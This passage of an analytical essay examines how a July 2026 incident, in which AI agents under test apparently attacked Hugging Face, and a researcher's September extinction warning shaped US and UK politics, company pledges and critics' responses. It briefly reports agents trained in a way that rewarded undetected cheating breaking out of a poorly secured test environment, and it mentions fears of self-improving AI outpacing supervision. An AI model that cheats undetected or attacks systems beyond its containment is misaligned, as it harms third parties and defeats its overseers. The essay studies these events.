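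Coxon's post may have reached its huge audience because it combined a dire prediction with a recent event that made the prediction easier to believe. Few people noticed when Sharma warned in February, before the break-in, that the world was in peril. The break-in also made little impression on the public, even alongside the employees' letter. With so few cases, this explanation is only a guess, and Coxon's wording was also blunter than Sharma's.

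Lichtenberg offers two other explanations. One is the backlash against data centres. Public opinion had been split evenly three ways, but in February and March 2026 a majority was opposed. Over the summer the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, one from each party, moved to pause or restrict construction. So by September Coxon was addressing people who already disliked the industry. But they also disliked it in July, when the Hugging Face disclosure failed to reach most of them, so the backlash can't be the whole explanation.

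The other explanation is what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more and more plausible because people keep hearing it. A post that happens to get early attention can start a cascade even if an almost identical earlier post did not. True claims can spread this way as easily as false ones, so 150 million views are not evidence that Coxon was right or wrong.

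### The first political reactions

Lichtenberg writes that the political response to Coxon was immediate and bipartisan in a way no earlier response had been. Within about 48 hours, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development, and a former British Treasury minister had called for a treaty on superintelligence.

The break-in had also produced a fast, bipartisan, but quieter response. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill would require companies to report incidents within 15 days and to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown, and companies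 that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day.

The bill would probably not have covered the incident that prompted it. It applies to systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing, but the Hugging Face attack involved an unreleased model and began inside a test. A concrete event can get legislators to act quickly, but the bill they write may not cover that kind of event.

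Some of what looked like a response to Coxon was already under way before his post of 8 September. On 10 September Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week, so they had very probably begun negotiating it before the post appeared. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, says the draft would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

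Lichtenberg also counts a Labour MP's proposed ban among the British reactions. This was probably Alex Sobel's bill, which ControlAI had drafted and which appeared the same day as Coxon's post. The resignation may have sped up all these efforts, but it didn't start them.

The extinction warning also met open opposition. The Pentagon rejected it, according to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026). President Trump called it a hoax, told a technology conference that robots would not be taking over, and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong president. Free Press Journal's *Attempted Coup* also reports an essay in which Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, accused effective altruists of using such warnings to take control of AI away from ordinary Americans.

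Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argues that industry insiders and political groups spread the idea that the warnings were a "psyop" (psychological operation). He also acknowledges that well-funded groups promote the warnings, so both messages had financial backing. A prediction is easier to dismiss as a hoax than a break-in that the company responsible has admitted, which may make concrete incidents more useful to anyone seeking support from both parties.

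### Company promises and the White House accord

The weekend after Coxon's resignation, Dario Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to pace their development. He wrote that no competitive pressure could justify letting models' capabilities advance faster than the work of aligning and monitoring them. Altman said OpenAI would welcome consistent federal safety requirements, and Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis supported independent oversight and a slower pace. Two safety researchers announced that they had left Google DeepMind, and one warned that humanity might be running out of time.

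Later that month OpenAI said it would withhold its latest model because of safety concerns, and Anthropic announced the delay to its next model in November. The public warnings may have made these decisions easier, but the companies also had reasons dating from the summer. According to Mint, Anthropic had said before Coxon left that it was taking steps to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

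At the end of September, Altman, Amodei, Musk and the heads of Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes it as voluntary and largely about measures such as internal and external safety audits. Trump called this self-policing. He had dismissed the extinction warning as a hoax weeks earlier but still agreed to audits, perhaps because supporting them doesn't require believing the warning. The accord also suited the companies because it imposed no legal duties.

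The administration has since gone somewhat further, so the president's posts are a poor guide to what his officials do. Hashim and colleagues report that its SI Force, a White House body on "super intelligence", gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. They also say that the MONITOR Act, one of the three leading bills, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, formalising what the administration already does in effect.

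### Which warning shaped the December bills

The bills before Congress in early December address both warnings. Mandatory incident reports and kill switches respond to what happened in July. Other provisions respond to the danger Coxon and Hubinger described, that AI could improve itself faster than people can supervise it. The SAFE AI Act would let officials require meaningful human oversight of AI development, which could effectively ban fully automated AI research. Lau and colleagues describe changes to the FRONTIER Act that would add audits and disclosure of AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement.

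A prediction of extinction can therefore lead to a specific rule if it says how the disaster might start, because that suggests what to inspect. But it is hard to give Coxon sole credit for these provisions, because companies were already discussing self-improving AI, and Amodei's essay made the pace of AI development a political subject the same week.

The bills have become less restrictive of state laws as they have developed. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would have stopped states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas such as audits and incident reports, and the Senate draft in September would also have overridden state laws. The December version of the FRONTIER Act would replace only weaker state laws. If extinction warnings were giving Congress an excuse to abolish state protections, we would expect the bills to have become more restrictive. But Democrats' victory in the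 November midterms could also explain the change.

Extinction warnings do not seem to have displaced local complaints about AI. Voters approved more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect electricity customers from data centres' costs. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, but because the poll combined the two, we can't tell how many were thinking about superintelligence.

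Congress had still not settled on which ideas to pass when AP reported on 4 December. Legislators disagreed about whether to override state standards and whether to create a new Senate committee. Their most prominent hearings that week were about Nvidia's chief executive and whether advanced chips could have reached China. AP says those hearings also increased the sense of urgency about AI, although they had little to do with extinction or rogue agents.

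Democrats have promised that once they take control in January, they will investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents. The new House caucus on AI safety plans to act as a rapid-response group when AI systems malfunction or are compromised. Both plans concern events like the July break-in. Sanders, meanwhile, said AI development should count as a national emergency. A new group called Irreplaceable started a campaign, modelled on the 1980s nuclear freeze campaign, to halt all frontier AI development.

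### Why the framing can't be isolated

A fair test would change only the framing, but these two warnings differed in almost every other way too. In July a company disclosed an embarrassing failure, while in September a young man quit his job, gave a newspaper an exclusive story and then went on television. Many people would find the resignation a better story even if it had been over bad hiring software.

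The order of the warnings also matters. The incidents made Coxon's prediction more credible, and without them his post might have failed, as Sharma's nearly did. Coxon in turn told millions of people about an incident they had missed. If Congress passes a law on incident reports, historians could reasonably credit the break-in, the resignation, or their sequence. The midterm campaign and the data-centre backlash would make the law's cause even harder to identify.

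An experiment could separate the effects of the two kinds of warning by randomly assigning people to read about the break-in, extinction, both or neither, and then asking them about particular bills. If warning of extinction helps only alongside a real incident, the group that read about both should support the bills more than the other groups do. Engagious's two scripts came closest to this, but they differed in several ways at once.

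### Sincere warnings that may still do harm

Most commentators in September either believed the extinction warnings or suspected a trick. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that the people issuing the warnings could instead be sincere but wrong, and could be making AI less safe.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) reposted their 2024 essay on p(doom) with a new preface. They wrote that estimates of existential risk from AI now influenced policy more than ever but were no more rigorous than before. They did not expect to stop anyone from using such numbers, but wanted policymakers to know that no validated method produced them. They also thought p(doom) culture was "actively counterproductive" to a broader idea of safety.

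In a follow-up essay, Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with much of what people in AI safety say about governments. A 2019 report from a group convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned that a respiratory pathogen could kill 50 to 80 million people, and estimated that preparing for one would cost most countries $1 to $2 per person per year. At least 11 high-level panels have made recommendations since the swine flu pandemic of 2009, but governments never carried out most of them. Even after Covid-19, governments provided only a fraction of the money needed. Narayanan and Kapoor blame voters, who reward spending on relief but not on preparation.

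Narayanan and Kapoor think cybersecurity is in an even worse state, because its experts rarely try to model a catastrophe. Lloyd's of London does not insure against severe state-backed cyberattacks, since the losses could be more than the insurance market can bear. Narayanan and Kapoor consider Amodei's claim that swarms of agents might take over the whole internet exaggerated but still worth studying.

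They argue that AI amplifies dangers societies have neglected for years, so governments should invest in resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from disasters. They object to treating AI's help with bioweapons as a problem for AI companies to solve by aligning their models. A country that could detect and contain outbreaks quickly would be safer whether an outbreak was caused by a terrorist using AI, a terrorist working without it, or no terrorist at all.

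They think extinction warnings do harm because the media favor them over these better-grounded risks, and they cite the reaction to Coxon as an example. Narayanan had earlier given up the claim that such warnings distract from present harms. The new claim is that the warnings distract from other catastrophic risks.

The case for resilience is strong whether or not AI ever causes extinction. There is a weaker case that extinction warnings undermine resilience. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that governments ignored careful, quantified warnings about pandemics for years before most people had heard of p(doom), which suggests that sober warnings often fail too. They also say it is hard not to empathise with people who want stronger rhetoric. To judge the effect of extinction warnings, we would need to know whether money or attention for resilience fell after September, or rose because frightened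 officials wanted to do something.

The Breakthrough Journal similarly complains that fear of extinction has diverted time and attention from how people might misuse AI. Its writers say they have no expertise in AI, but they have spent much of their careers criticising apocalyptic claims by environmentalists. They cite a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, which ruled out nuclear war as a route to extinction because there are too few working warheads. Such a war could still kill hundreds of millions of people, or perhaps billions, so a government that worried only about extinction would overlook it.

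They also interpret the Hugging Face attack very differently from Coxon. They argue that OpenAI's training had rewarded agents for undetected cheating. The company then gave the agents impossible tasks and vast computing budgets, switched off standard safeguards, and confined them in a poorly secured test environment. They see the attack as a failure of training and containment that the company can fix. But people who fear loss of control also worry about training that accidentally rewards bad behaviour. The two sides disagree mainly about whether companies will still be able to notice and correct such mistakes when their systems are much more capable.

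### Old arguments and new ones

Several critics repeated what they had said in 2023. In a *Wired* interview quoted by *Salon*, Timnit Gebru said that the "machine-god narrative" was meant to distract people from autonomous weapons, the climate and employers who use AI as an excuse to fire workers. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, said that regulating "a future fantasy" would mean giving up on governing today's technology. *Prospect*, which quotes him, also quotes Emily Bender's complaint that journalists treat people in the industry as experts and put critics in a "sceptics box". Coxon's rapid fame supports Bender's complaint, since few journalists asked what a researcher who trains models knows about how humanity might end.

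Arc Digital called apocalyptic scenarios a useful distraction for anyone who opposes regulating existing AI. But in autumn 2026, the best-known opponents of regulation mostly attacked those scenarios, as Trump and Sankar did. Arc Digital also misattributed Hubinger's 10% estimate to the researcher who resigned.

The Nation made a more specific version of the distraction argument, that fear of AI escaping human control helps people avoid thinking about AI that does exactly what it is told. Its main example is Lavender, an AI tool that, according to the journalist Yuval Abraham, the Israeli army used to draw up lists of people to kill in Gaza. Rules requiring checks on whether a model might escape control would do little about an army using one as intended. But the magazine doesn't show that war would have received more attention without Coxon, and it also calls for international controls on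 AI similar to those on nuclear weapons.

In a bigger change from 2023, more critics accepted the warnings as sincere. According to Prospect, Silicon Valley now believes its own myths. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* calls the risk unquantifiable but says many people in the industry honestly fear it. It adds that warnings that could pause data-centre construction would be terrible marketing for the companies, although they can help a whistleblower's career.

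Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the industry's claims, took a middle position. *Two dire warnings, one from Terence Tao* (Marcus, 2026) pairs Coxon's warning with that of a leading mathematician who fears that AI is discouraging mathematicians from sharing their work. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* quotes Marcus as saying that Coxon exaggerated what AI will do soon but gave a disconcerting and plausible account of how people at two leading laboratories think. The site's writer mocked the probabilities but also criticised left-leaning commentators for reflexively dismissing the whole warning.

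Forlini made a more practical objection, writing that Coxon had failed to tell people what to do. This was a little unfair, because he had urged researchers to call for different conditions and suggested a possible ban. But most of the people who saw his post don't work at an AI laboratory, and research on fear appeals suggests that the lack of clear advice for them could have weakened its effect. Irreplaceable's campaign gives the public something to support, though it began almost three months later.

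Scott Alexander, a blogger who takes extinction risk seriously, defended Coxon and Hinton against the charge of corporate scheming. His Astral Codex Ten post *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* argues that experts without ties to the companies are just as worried. It cites a survey of 1,580 AI researchers in which, by its account, over half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. It also says Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, long before he had a company to promote. Alexander addressed whether the danger is real in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. Pinker, a psychologist, had argued that intelligence is not a single quantity that can grow without limit. Alexander replied that AI models keep getting more intelligent in the ordinary sense of the word and will eventually surpass people.

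Alexander's history is good evidence that the warnings did not begin as a sales tactic. It doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because they already accept that the people giving the warnings are sincere. It also doesn't show that newspapers and legislators divide their attention sensibly after hearing a sincere warning.
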